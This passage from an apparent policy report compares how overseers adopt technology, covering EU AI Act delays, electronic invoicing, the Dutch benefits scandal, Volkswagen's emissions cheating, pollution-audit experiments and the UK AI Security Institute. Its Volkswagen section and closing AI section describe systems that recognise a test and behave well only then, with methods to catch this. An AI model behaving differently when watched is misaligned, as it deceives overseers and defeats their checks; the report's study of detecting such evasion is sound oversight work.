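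When the Commission proposed the change in November 2025, it said that governments had been slow to appoint authorities and that the technical standards were not ready. These standards are supposed to turn a general duty, such as appropriate accuracy, into something a developer can test. The Commission's guidance was late too. Its consultation on draft guidelines about which systems count as high-risk ran until 23 June 2026, less than six weeks before the original start date, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*. The New York Times, as Uuk summarises it, attributed the change partly to fears that the Act would make European companies less competitive.

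The case for waiting is that an authority cannot audit a system against a standard that does not exist. New York's hiring law shows the risk of making an agency enforce a technical law before the agency is ready. With 16 more months, authorities could hire analysts, agree on methods and practise on a few systems. But governments had already missed their deadline for appointing authorities, some by more than a year, so it would be optimistic to assume they will use the time well.

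The argument against waiting is that deployers will keep adopting AI in the meantime. If METR's doubling time of 3.6 months holds, the length of software task that AI can manage will grow about 22-fold in 16 months. That figure overstates the likely change in many high-risk systems, because a bank's credit model in late 2027 may look much like today's. It is more relevant if banks and employers hand credit and employment decisions to AI agents, which an authority would need new skills and tools to examine.

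The delay also increases the number of high-risk systems that are exempt from the rules, which later hiring cannot reverse. The Act generally exempts systems already on the market when the rules begin, unless their design then changes significantly. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could therefore avoid rules that apply to an identical tool launched in January 2028, which gives developers a reason to launch early. Public authorities' systems must comply by 2030 in any case, but private employers and banks face no such deadline.

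Overseers will also lose evidence in the meantime. Until December 2027, developers and deployers have no duty under the Act to keep logs for high-risk systems. From then, some deployers, including public bodies and lenders, will also have to assess how a system affects people's fundamental rights and send the results to the authority. That assessment duty could be a considerable improvement on New York's hiring law. The EU might have done better to postpone the duties that depend on unfinished standards and start with simple record-keeping, so that authorities could learn what kinds of system they were about to oversee.

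The AI Office has ample legal power on paper over general-purpose models, apart from the doubt over internal tests. It mainly lacks independent access to evidence of incidents, and it probably has too few skilled staff to verify what developers report. National authorities still lack legal power over most high-risk systems because the EU postponed it, and their skill is largely unknown. Overseers' slow adoption of AI caused none of these gaps, but a shortage of tools could become a serious problem once millions of log entries begin to arrive.

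## Tax authorities: electronic invoices and automated fraud detection

Tax authorities in many countries are an exception to the first premise, that overseers adopt technology later than the organisations they oversee. They switched to electronic invoices before most of the businesses they tax, then required those businesses by law to follow. But the Dutch tax authority also adopted automated risk scoring early, and became part of one of Europe's worst recent administrative scandals.

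### How the software matches invoices

Most countries charge value added tax (VAT). Each business adds the tax to its sales, deducts the VAT it has paid on its own purchases, and passes the rest to the government. A business can therefore lower its tax bill by under-reporting sales or exaggerating purchases. With paper invoices, an inspector who suspected either had to compare the business's books with those of its customers or suppliers.

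Under electronic invoicing, the law first sets a format in which every invoice gives both businesses' tax numbers, the date, the price and the tax in fields that software can read. In France, an ordinary PDF attached to an email does not meet this requirement (Salvador, 2026, *France moves business invoicing beyond the emailed PDF*). The seller then sends the invoice data to the tax authority, directly or through an approved company, and the authority's software compares the data with both businesses' tax returns.

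Suppose a seller charges a buyer 100 plus 20% VAT but reports a sale of only 80. The seller pays 16 in tax on the sale, while the buyer deducts 20, so the government loses 4. The software finds the mismatch even though nobody suspected either business, and the invoice on file shows that the seller's figure is wrong.

An examiner with a spreadsheet cannot search this widely, though the search needs only arithmetic, not AI. It works because the buyer, unlike the seller, wants the invoice to show the full price, since that lowers the buyer's tax bill.

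Matching works much less well when the buyer has no such interest. A household that pays cash for a haircut claims no deduction, so the hairdresser can leave the sale out. Matching also misses some frauds in which both records are correct. A company may issue a proper invoice, collect 20 in VAT from the buyer and disappear without paying it. The authority can see that the VAT was never paid, but by then it may have nobody to collect it from.

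### From Latin America to Europe

Chile introduced electronic invoices in 2003, at first as an option. Brazil began to require them in 2008, and by 2014 Mexico had extended its own requirement to nearly all businesses. *Digitalization to Improve Tax Compliance* (Bellon, Chang and colleagues, 2019) reports that more than 50 countries had some form of the system by 2019, ten of them in Latin America and the Caribbean.

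Most of Europe made electronic invoices compulsory later. Italy required them between businesses from 2019, but needed special permission under EU law. Member states have not needed that permission since 2025, according to Grant Thornton's *ViDA and digital reporting*. Belgium has required structured invoices for almost all domestic sales between businesses since 1 January 2026 (Zimbio, *Belgium E-Invoicing After Year One*, 2026). In France, large and mid-sized companies had to start issuing them on 1 September 2026, and smaller ones have another year. The French rules affect even owners of holiday cottages (Lilley, *New e-billing rules start today*, 2026). The European Commission (2025) says that digital reporting will cover cross-border sales between businesses from July 2030, and that countries with their own real-time systems must bring them into line by 2035.

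Poorer countries therefore led richer ones, the reverse of the pattern among financial authorities adopting AI. One likely reason is that they had more to gain. Peru, for example, has been losing 30% to 40% of its potential VAT revenue since 2005.

### What changed in Peru

Peru's tax authority had offered electronic invoices since the 2000s, and from 2014 it made them compulsory in stages. It started with 238 of the largest invoice issuers, added 1,298 more large firms with deadlines in 2015 and 2016, and then gave 11,807 mostly smaller firms until December 2016. Tens of thousands of small firms followed in 2018. Only 40–60% of firms had switched by the original deadlines, so the authority extended them by about a year on average.

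Bellon and colleagues, writing for the International Monetary Fund, used these stages as a natural experiment. They used tax returns up to the end of 2017 from about 78,000 firms to compare firms whose deadline had arrived with firms whose deadline had not. The two groups' figures had moved in parallel in the six quarters before a deadline, which makes the comparison more credible.

In the first year after the deadline, reported sales rose by 6.6%, purchases by 4.5% and value added (roughly, sales minus purchases) by 5.9%, relative to firms that did not yet have to switch. These averages include firms that missed the deadline. Among firms that did switch, the estimated rise in reported sales was about 15%.

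By the fourth quarter after the deadline, reported value added was up by around 15%, while employment had risen by just over 2%. Firms producing that much more would probably have needed more workers, so most of the increase was probably business they had previously hidden or failed to record.

The effect on tax is less certain. VAT payments rose by an estimated 4.5% in the first year, with a plausible range from a 2% fall to an 11% rise. Part of the explanation is that when Peruvian firms other than exporters have paid more VAT on purchases than they owe on sales, they get a credit towards future VAT instead of a cash refund. Many firms that declared more sales used old credits to cover the extra tax. Retailers, which buy from many suppliers, claimed so many new credits that their payments fell by about a fifth.

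Smaller firms accounted for nearly all of the change. They paid over 5% more VAT, while there was almost no effect on large firms, which auditors already watched closely. The smaller firms produced less than a fifth of the value added in the data, so a 5% rise in their payments would increase the total by only about 1%. That helps explain why Peru's total VAT revenue did not visibly improve. It fell from 8.8% of GDP in 2014 to 7.8% in 2017, during an economic slowdown.

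The study also left out thousands of firms that auditors had caught in fake transactions. No more than 20% of them adopted electronic invoices, and many closed once audits began. The results therefore apply to ordinary businesses that under-report, and show little about professional fraudsters.

By 2017 the Peruvian authority was receiving the invoice data but had not yet significantly changed how it chose firms to audit. Firms seem to have reported more because they thought somebody might check, or because electronic records reduced their mistakes. If fear was the main reason, the effect could fade once firms notice that nobody is checking. An authority that used the data might collect a good deal more tax.

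### Other studies of electronic invoices

The journal version of the Peruvian study, *Digitalization to improve tax compliance* (Bellon, Dabla-Norris and colleagues, 2022), kept the main result that sales, purchases and VAT liabilities rose by more than 5% in the first year. Newer evidence from Rwanda is more encouraging about the amount of tax collected. In *E-invoicing, tax audits and VAT compliance*, Murasi, Karangwa and Kotsogiannis used all of the country's tax filings from 2012 to 2019 and found that electronic invoicing raised firms' net VAT payments and made VAT audits more efficient, a gain Peru had not yet pursued.

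São Paulo in Brazil gave customers tax rebates and lottery tickets if they asked for a receipt, which created a second record of sales to households. Reported sales rose by 21% and net tax revenue by 9.3% over four years, according to a study by Joana Naritomi that Bellon and colleagues cite.

Other results are weaker. In China, computerised invoices raised revenue at first, but part of the gain disappeared within a few years. In Ecuador, the tax authority wrote to firms whose declared sales were lower than third-party records implied. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal found in *Dodging the Taxman* (2017) that the firms that corrected their returns declared more sales, but also added 96 cents of costs for every extra dollar of sales. Their declared profits, and so their income tax, hardly changed. The authority could check sales much better than costs, and firms shifted their misreporting to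 costs.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority also pays benefits, including one introduced in 2005 to help parents with childcare costs. In 2013 it adopted a "risk classification model", which scored applications by how likely they were to contain errors. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model learned partly from experience, without programmers specifying each change. It used Dutch citizenship as an input and gave higher scores to applicants who were not citizens.

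The official handling a case could not see what produced the score. The authority suspended payments to the parents it selected and asked them for more evidence, but often refused to say what was wrong or missing. A forgotten signature or a late contribution could count as fraud. Parents had to repay every euro they had received, sometimes for very small mistakes, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). One couple had to repay €1,500 a month, more than the mother earned. When they fell behind, penalties mounted, and their two daughters went into care. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) reports that courts removed 3,104 children from affected families, though some might have gone into care anyway.

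By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied for compensation and the government had recognised 43,753 as victims, with an average award of about €40,400 (Palmen, 2026, *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen*). The number of recognised victims may be too high. According to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), the newspaper NRC found that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents, based on accounts from seven people closely involved in the assessments. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2026), the junior minister responsible, called NRC's account incorrect and incomplete, and refused to settle the matter by reassessing every family. Even if NRC is right, more than 20,000 parents may have been real victims.

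None of these figures measures how many people the model harmed, because some of the wrongful demands date from before 2013 and human investigators selected many families without using the model. Amnesty International itself calls the model a small but important part of the scandal.

The Dutch government is still compensating victims of the childcare benefits scandal. In November 2026 a court in The Hague published a ruling that the state was liable for harm to one victim's children, according to the parliamentary questions *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026). The government aims to offer every eligible parent compensation for additional losses by the end of 2027. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reported in September that the foundation handling most of these claims was finishing about 300 a month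 and would need to finish at least 675.

### Why nobody stopped it sooner

The authority had a strong reason not to look for mistakes, because it had to show that its fraud detection recovered enough money to cover its costs, and a wrongful demand counted as a success unless somebody overturned it. It also started using the model without assessing the risk of discrimination. Amnesty International found that responsibility for outside oversight was fragmented, that no overseer had binding powers to protect human rights in such systems, and that the authority kept journalists, politicians and oversight bodies from learning how the model worked.

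Some officials did object. Sandra Palmen, now the junior minister in charge of the compensation, was a legal adviser in the benefits service in 2017. That year she wrote a memo arguing that the service had acted unlawfully towards a group of parents and should compensate them. Managers set the memo aside, and parliament didn't see it until 2020.

Judges did little to help either. For years, until 2019, the highest administrative court accepted that a parent could lose the whole benefit over a small error. *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (NL Times, 2024) reports that a parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2024 that the judiciary had offered no protection.

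The National Ombudsman criticised the tax authority in 2017, and the scandal became public in 2018 because parents, their lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament persisted. In July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority reported on how the tax authority had used applicants' nationality. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the Data Protection Authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

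Anyone with access to the model could easily have tested it much earlier. As in the bank example, an examiner could have run matched pairs of applications through it, this time differing only in citizenship. Because citizenship was an input, the examiner would probably have found different scores within an afternoon.

### An overseer that adopts too fast

An overseer that adopts AI becomes a deployer and must itself be audited. The Dutch authority's model for checking citizens went without effective checks for years. Overseers that rush to buy AI to close the adoption gap may add to the number of unaudited systems. These systems can do more damage than a bank's, because a family can't switch tax authorities the way it can switch banks.

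This objection is a good reason to audit overseers' systems before they go into use, but a weaker reason to avoid them, because much of the harm depends on what happens after a system selects someone. Suppose a model flags 5,000 of 100,000 applications and catches 1,000 with serious errors. The other 4,000 families have done nothing seriously wrong. A phone call from an official would take a few minutes of their time, but if the authority stops their payments until they prove their innocence, some will be unable to pay the rent. The Dutch authority stopped payments, under rules so harsh that even an unbiased model would have ruined people.

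A model that learns from its own results can also overestimate mistakes in the groups that officials check most. Suppose a tenth of applications contain a small mistake, whatever the applicant's nationality. Officials check 1,000 of 10,000 non-citizens and 1,000 of 90,000 citizens, and find 100 mistakes in each group. A model that treats unchecked applications as correct would calculate a mistake rate nine times as high for non-citizens, and officials who followed it would check even more of them. It is unclear whether the Dutch model had this problem, but a human reviewer who saw only a score could not have noticed it.

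Outsiders still struggle to examine such systems. Rotterdam used machine learning to score welfare recipients for investigation. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, obtained the model only after requests and months of negotiation, then showed that it systematically flagged vulnerable groups as suspicious. In May 2026 a Dutch commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, NL Times reported.

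### Which advantages of invoicing AI overseers share

Tax authorities have the power to set the format of the evidence. They can refuse a buyer's deduction if the invoice is in the wrong format, so buyers insist on the right one. AI overseers have this power only in part. The EU's AI Act, for example, will require high-risk systems to keep logs, but it specifies little about what the logs of most such systems must contain. Without a common format, an authority would have to write new software for each developer's logs.

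Invoices are also easy to count and, more importantly, to check against a second record. A bank's AI decisions are just as easy to count, but usually no second record shows what the decision should have been. Some uses of AI produce one later. For example, a hospital can compare sepsis alerts with patients' eventual diagnoses, and an overseer could require hospitals to report both in a fixed format. Matching records is promising in such cases, but it would work poorly for hiring because nobody learns how the rejected candidates would have performed.

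The last advantage is that a tax authority can hope to pay for its software from the extra tax it collects. The US Consolidated Audit Trail also made firms report in a common format, but it collects no tax, and exchanges and brokers have spent years disputing its cost. Most AI overseers collect no tax either. They could try to fund themselves from fines, but the Dutch case shows the danger of making fraud detection pay for itself. That danger is smaller with invoices, because a firm that receives a wrongful demand can point to the invoice, whereas a parent in the Dutch case could not contest a score.

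The authorities that introduced electronic invoices had the legal power, access to evidence and tools they needed, and collecting tax gave them an incentive to find the truth. Peru's authority, however, was slow to use its data. In the Dutch case, the bodies that should have checked the tax authority lacked access to evidence about its model, and the authority had an incentive to conceal its mistakes. It had adopted the model before anyone could audit it, so neither problem came from slow adoption.

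## Pollution and workplace inspectors: Volkswagen, sensors and field experiments

From model year 2009 to 2016, Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software that recognised the official emissions test and fully cleaned the exhaust only during the test. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which oversees car emissions, missed this for years, although one of its own engineers had invented the kind of equipment that exposed it. The case is a good test of whether an overseer needs better technology or needs to make better use of what it has. Unlike in the earlier cases, economists have also tested remedies for weak inspection in randomised experiments.

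### How the software recognised a test

Before a car model can go on sale in the United States, the manufacturer has to test it on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. The driver follows a published script that sets the car's speed at every moment. The main script lasts 1,874 seconds, about half an hour. Using the same script for every car makes the results comparable, but it also lets an engineer program a car to recognise the script.

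From 2006, Volkswagen's engineers designed software to recognise the official emissions test, according to a statement of facts that the company agreed with the U.S. Department of Justice. They had realised that they could not design a diesel engine that would both meet new limits on nitrogen oxides, a harmful group of gases, and attract enough buyers. If the car's movements matched the test's set driving pattern, the software ran the emission controls properly. Otherwise it cut them back, and the car emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. In the larger engines, this saved some of the urea solution that cleans the exhaust, so the car could have a smaller urea tank and a bigger boot.

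Around 2012, parts of the exhaust system began to fail, and the engineers suspected that the software was keeping some cars in test mode on the road. They made it also check whether the steering wheel was being turned, since nobody turns it during a test on rollers. Volkswagen installed the new version in existing cars during maintenance and told regulators and customers that the update was meant to improve the cars.

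### A study that cost about $69,000

The discovery was partly an accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research organisation, wanted to show European legislators that diesel cars could be clean. American emissions limits were stricter, so the ICCT planned to use diesels sold in the United States as its example. It gave West Virginia University about $69,000 to test some, according to the researchers' slides, *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

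The university's researchers used a portable emissions measurement system, which samples a car's exhaust as it drives. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported results for three cars on five routes in California. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. A BMW stayed at or below the limit except on a hilly route, where it emitted about 10 times the limit.

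The researchers also had the two Volkswagens tested on rollers at a laboratory of the California Air Resources Board, the state's regulator. The Jetta emitted half the limit there, and the Passat just over a third. Since the same cars met the limit in the laboratory, broken parts could hardly explain their high emissions on the road.

Even in road tests, the results depended on the route. The Passat's emissions averaged six times the limit on a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, but stayed within it on flat stretches of motorway under cruise control. A regulator who made only one short trip on such a road might have found nothing wrong.

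Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anybody of cheating, and they warned that three cars were too few for general conclusions. Getting an explanation required legal power over Volkswagen. The EPA and the Californian regulator spent about 18 months asking increasingly specific questions and running their own tests, while Volkswagen employees blamed innocent technical problems, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. The company admitted cheating in September 2015, when it risked being unable to sell its new models in the United States. The $4.3 billion in penalties came on top of earlier settlements worth $15.7 billion.

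### Technology or an unpredictable test

The EPA could have run the same road tests itself. In 1995 Leo Breton, one of its engineers, built a device called ROVER that sat in the back seat of a car and measured the car's emissions as it drove. Maryland Today's *Smoked Out* reports that ROVER helped show in 1998 that truck engine makers were using software to cheat in tests, which led to a $1 billion settlement. In 2001 the EPA closed Breton's laboratory and stopped using ROVER on cars.

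The EPA kept using portable equipment to test trucks, which polluted much more than the few diesel cars then on American roads. Margo Oge, who ran the agency's transport office until 2012, told the Associated Press that "we could have caught it" by testing diesel cars the same way, but she did not regret the decision. Keyser (2015), in *US regulator missed its best chance to catch VW cheating*, adds that Congress had cut the agency's budget by 21% since 2010. Given what the EPA knew at the time, the choice seems reasonable.

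The EPA checked Volkswagen's 2009 models by repeating the official tests on its own rollers, and it got the same results as the company. Repeating a predictable test can expose a manufacturer that has invented its figures, but it will not catch a car designed to pass that test.

The EPA could probably have caught the early version of the software without portable equipment. That version looked for the published scripts, so an examiner who drove the car at different speeds on the same rollers would have switched it into its dirty mode. The later version might have been harder to catch this way, because a driver has to steer on the road but not on rollers, so a steering wheel that never moved could reveal any roller test.

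EPA officials argued that Volkswagen might have configured its software to beat road tests as well as lab tests. Experts thought this unlikely because a road test has no pattern that a car can easily detect, according to *The EPA closed the lab that might have caught VW years ago*, a story archived by News Sniffer. An unpredictable test therefore mattered more than new technology, although portable equipment is a very good way to make a test unpredictable. The certification test that eClinicalWorks passed was predictable, as the lab tests were.

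Colorado's roadside sensors fit the argument about slow adopters better than the rest of the story does. They measured exhaust as cars drove past and recorded odd readings from Volkswagens before the West Virginia study did, but nobody noticed until afterwards. The EPA said that such data were large in volume, of unknown quality and expensive to prepare. With better software for searching the data, regulators might have caught Volkswagen earlier, without first having to suspect a particular company.

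### How regulators changed their testing

Within days of accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told manufacturers that it would test any car under conditions that drivers might reasonably encounter. Its "special testing" includes variations on the official scripts, new scripts and road tests with portable equipment. The agency keeps the details secret. In January 2017 it accused Fiat Chrysler of using an illegal device in Jeep Grand Cherokees and Ram trucks.

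The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018) concluded that the agency's controls now gave reasonable assurance of detecting fraud. It also found that the EPA had no written procedure for special testing and so might drop it when money was short, much as it had dropped ROVER. The number of staff checking cars had not grown since 2012, although the numbers of applications and cars on the road had, and special testing added to their work.

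By 2014 a European Commission working group was already preparing to add road tests to the approval process for new cars (ICCT, 2014). The EU began to require road tests for new models in 2017.

### Automatic air monitors in China

In China, local officials had a reason to under-report pollution, because the central government promotes those who meet its targets. In the 2010s the government introduced automatic monitors that published readings in real time, which made the figures much harder to alter.

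In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) measured how reported levels of PM10, airborne particles up to ten micrometres across, changed when 123 cities switched to automated monitoring. They compared readings from 654 monitoring stations just before and just after each city's switch. The air is unlikely to have become much dirtier on exactly those days, so a sudden jump probably came from the change in reporting.

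Reported PM10 rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. People also searched online more often for face masks and air filters, so the earlier false readings had probably led some of them to protect themselves too little.

The evidence is stronger for the country as a whole than for any one city. The American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022) notes that the estimated change was positive in more than 70% of cities, but clearly distinguishable from chance in only 33 cities. Differences between the old and new instruments could also explain some of the jump. However, Greenstone and colleagues found in an earlier version of the paper that under-reporting was greater in poorer cities, which instrument differences would not easily explain.

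The study shows that automation made reporting more honest, but it does not show that the air became cleaner. The automatic readings also did not immediately become proof against polluters. In 2016 China's environment ministry told officials that data collected on site took precedence over automatic readings as evidence for enforcement, Dialogue Earth reported. Inspectors could still use the automatic readings to decide where to go.

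Local governments may also have found a way around the reform. The central government transferred control of the monitoring stations from them to six companies that it chose and paid. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that local governments then bought more from the companies monitoring them. According to their slides, a company's chance of winning such a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%, and reported pollution fell after it won one. Cleaner air could explain some of that fall. The researchers attribute the extra contracts to officials' hopes of promotion. A centrally paid monitor is not independent if the organisation it monitors can pay it for other work.

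### Changing who pays the auditor in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants with high pollution potential must have an outside auditor measure their emissions three times a year. As with New York's hiring law, the audited organisation chose and paid the auditor. A plant typically paid about 24,000 rupees, less than the cost of taking and analysing the samples, so some auditors were presumably making up readings.

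Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator to test a different system over two years. They took 473 plants in two regions and randomly placed about half under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A common fund paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
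- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just within it. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to do so, which implies a rate of about 6%. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come only from hiring more honest people.

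About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. If readings followed a bell curve, a fall of that size would move a plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

The gain came entirely from changes in who chose the auditors, how they were paid and whether anyone checked their work. The auditors got no better equipment, and they used the same instruments and methods as the engineers who rechecked them.

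There did not have to be many repeat visits. If an auditor falsified four reports and each had a 20% chance of a recheck, the chance of at least one recheck was 59%, which is a serious risk for somebody who could lose the right to work as an auditor.

The experiment has important limits. The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment could not separate their effects, though other evidence suggested that the accuracy bonus helped. They think the changes depend on each other, because a well-paid auditor might still take a bribe if nobody rechecked the readings. About three in ten plants submitted no audit in a given year, and the new rules did not clearly change that. The results come from small and medium-sized plants, mostly textile factories, in one state, whose regulator often punished violations once it had evidence.

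### More visits to the same plants

The same researchers also tried more frequent inspections in Gujarat at about the same time. In the experiment reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), the regulator doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants and spread the extra visits among them at random. These plants complied only slightly more than the rest.

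Duflo and colleagues reported in an earlier abstract that the regulator was more than twice as likely to inspect these plants and cite them for breaking pollution standards. But it was no more likely to find extreme polluters, meaning plants that emitted more than five times the limit. A regulator that reported only its inspections and citations would have looked much more successful than it was.

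Random visits are an inefficient way to find a few very bad plants. If five plants in 100 are extreme polluters, ten random visits will find at least one of them half the time or less, while an inspector with local knowledge might find three in ten visits. Gujarat's regulator was already using its judgement to choose which plants to visit. Half of the plants received less than one visit a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten.

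Duflo and colleagues fitted a model to the experiment and calculated that visits chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits. They also concluded that the regulator had poor information about how much each plant polluted, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Technology could therefore be useful, provided it helps inspectors choose which plants to visit.

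This result is compatible with the success of random rechecks in the audit experiment, because those rechecks were meant to make auditors afraid to lie. An auditor signs many reports and has a licence to lose, so a modest chance of a check on each report can influence them all. A plant that pollutes slightly too much has less to fear from one extra visit.

### Machine learning for choosing whom to inspect

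Inspectors' judgement is better than chance, and a statistical model might be better still. The strongest study of workplaces is *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023). The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had listed workplaces with high injury rates and chosen some of them at random for inspection, so the researchers could compare similar workplaces with and without a visit. They found that an inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%.

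Johnson and colleagues then used machine learning to identify which workplaces OSHA should have visited. Inspecting a safer workplace can sometimes prevent more injuries than inspecting a more dangerous one. If one factory is expected to have 20 injuries and an inspection would prevent one, while another is expected to have ten and an inspection would prevent three, the inspector should visit the second. The researchers estimated that OSHA could have prevented roughly twice as many injuries by choosing the workplaces where inspections would prevent the most. Choosing those with the most expected injuries, which are easier to predict, would have done nearly as well.

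In *Machine Learning for Environmental Monitoring* (2018), Hino, Benami and Brooks used a model to predict which facilities discharging pollution into American waters would fail an inspection. Sending inspectors to the facilities with the highest predicted risk could have found more than seven times as many violations as current practice. This fell to about twice as many when the researchers gave every facility some chance of inspection and kept within each state's inspection budget.

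These gains come from simulations. The 2.4 injuries prevented are an experimental result, because OSHA inspected workplaces at random, but the doubling is a calculation about inspections that OSHA never made. A model trained on past inspections has little data on facilities that inspectors avoided, and companies may behave differently once they work out what attracts an inspection. Counting violations can also mislead, as Gujarat's extra citations did.

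Inspectors may ignore the model too. Suppose they now find violations on 10% of visits, and a model could raise that to 70%. If they follow it for only half of their visits and choose the rest as before, they will find violations on 40%. They keep half of the gain in this example, but they may keep less in practice. *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024) evaluated a pilot in an inspection department. Both a simple and a more sophisticated algorithm predicted violations better than the inspectors did. The inspectors often overrode the algorithms, partly to pursue other aims of the department, and the department's decisions did not improve.

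An agency can test whether a model helps by using it to choose half of its visits, letting inspectors choose the other half, and comparing the serious faults found in each. The FDA could run such a trial as it introduces AI agents for inspections. How often a model is used is a poor measure of whether it helps. For example, the number of audits that Brazil's Alice tool has triggered does not show how many faults auditors would have found without it.

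### Technology, incentives and visits compared

| Remedy | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic air monitors in China | Reported PM10 up 35% | Readings before and after the switch at 654 stations |
| Gujarat auditors assigned at random, paid centrally and rechecked | False passes down 80%, pollution down 0.21 standard deviations | Randomised experiment with 473 plants |
| Twice as many inspections in Gujarat | Compliance up only slightly | Randomised experiment |
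| Machine learning to choose workplaces for OSHA | About twice as many injuries prevented | Simulation |
| Machine learning to choose US water polluters | Two to seven times as many violations found | Simulation |

The results measure different things, so the size of the numbers doesn't show which remedy works best. The Gujarat audit reform has the best evidence, because a randomised experiment traced its effect from honest reports to lower pollution. The Chinese monitors have the next best evidence and are the clearest case of new technology itself improving oversight. They took control of the figures away from people with a reason to change them, which changed incentives as much as equipment.

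Extra visits had the least effect, although overseers often ask for money to make them. Machine learning might make the same visits more productive, but its advantage over a good inspector is largely unproven in the field.

### What could carry over to audits of AI

The Volkswagen lesson applies most directly to AI. A developer or deployer that knows how an overseer tests its AI system can make the system behave well in that test. To guard against this, the overseer can also test the system as ordinary users meet it and compare the results. Suppose the bank examiner described earlier runs 400 matched pairs of loan applications through a model that the bank has provided for testing, and the model treats the applications in three pairs unequally. The examiner then submits 400 similar pairs through the bank's website, and the bank's system treats 60 pairs unequally. The examiner could tell from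 the difference that something was wrong before anybody had seen the code.

Outsiders can test only the systems they have access to. The West Virginia researchers did not need Volkswagen's permission to drive a Jetta, and anyone can question a public chatbot, but nobody outside a hospital can run its sepsis model. For systems like that, an overseer needs a legal right to test the version in daily use.

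The Gujarat audit reform could carry over to laws that rely on third-party auditors. New York City could charge employers a fixed fee, assign each one an auditor and have a second auditor repeat a fifth of the audits. Rechecks would work well for impact ratios, because two competent auditors with the same data should get the same number. They would work less well for judging whether a general-purpose model is safe, because honest experts may disagree. A bonus for agreeing with the second auditor might then reward conventional opinions more than accurate ones. The Chinese contracts suggest that auditors should also be barred from selling other services to the companies they audit.

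Automatic monitoring is harder to apply to AI. Under the EU's AI Act, developers and deployers will keep their own logs, much as Chinese cities once controlled their own monitoring stations. To make tampering easier to detect, a company could send its overseer a digital fingerprint of each day's log, a short code that changes if anyone later edits an entry. The fingerprint would not expose an entry that was false from the start. An inspector can also check a pollution reading by measuring the air again, whereas a log may be the only record of what an AI system did.

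Most overseers of AI will probably have to wait before using machine learning to choose whom to inspect, because they have made few inspections. OSHA had years of injury reports and inspections to learn from. When overseers of AI begin inspecting, they should make some visits at random. Random visits find few serious offenders, but without them overseers will never learn which offenders their usual way of choosing misses.

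Before 2015 the EPA had skilled engineers, the right tools and legal power over Volkswagen. It had adopted those tools early but stopped using them on diesel cars, where they turned out to matter, so it lacked evidence from ordinary driving. Gujarat's auditors lacked an incentive to report the truth, a problem unrelated to slow adoption. Late adoption explains more in China, where the central government lacked reliable evidence until it automated the monitors. But it needed automated monitors because local officials had an incentive to lie.

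## Specialist public teams: the UK AI Security Institute and its alternatives

The British government set up a new technical body, the AI Security Institute, to test the most advanced AI models, and hired people who already knew the subject. The overseers in the earlier cases mostly had to fit new technology into organisations built for other work. The institute now has some of the strongest testing skills of any public body, but it has no legal power over the companies whose models it tests.

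### How Britain built the institute

The government announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in April 2023 and chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead it. When Hogarth arrived in June, the science department employed one researcher who specialised in frontier models, the most capable AI models. That November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, its founding document, argued that governments could regulate AI effectively only if they understood it better, and said the institute would provide technical tools for regulation as well as research.

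By mid-2026 the AI Security Institute, which the government had renamed in 2025, had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. It also had priority access to publicly funded computers worth over £1.5 billion, which it shares with other researchers. In October HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million, nearly twice the institute's annual budget.

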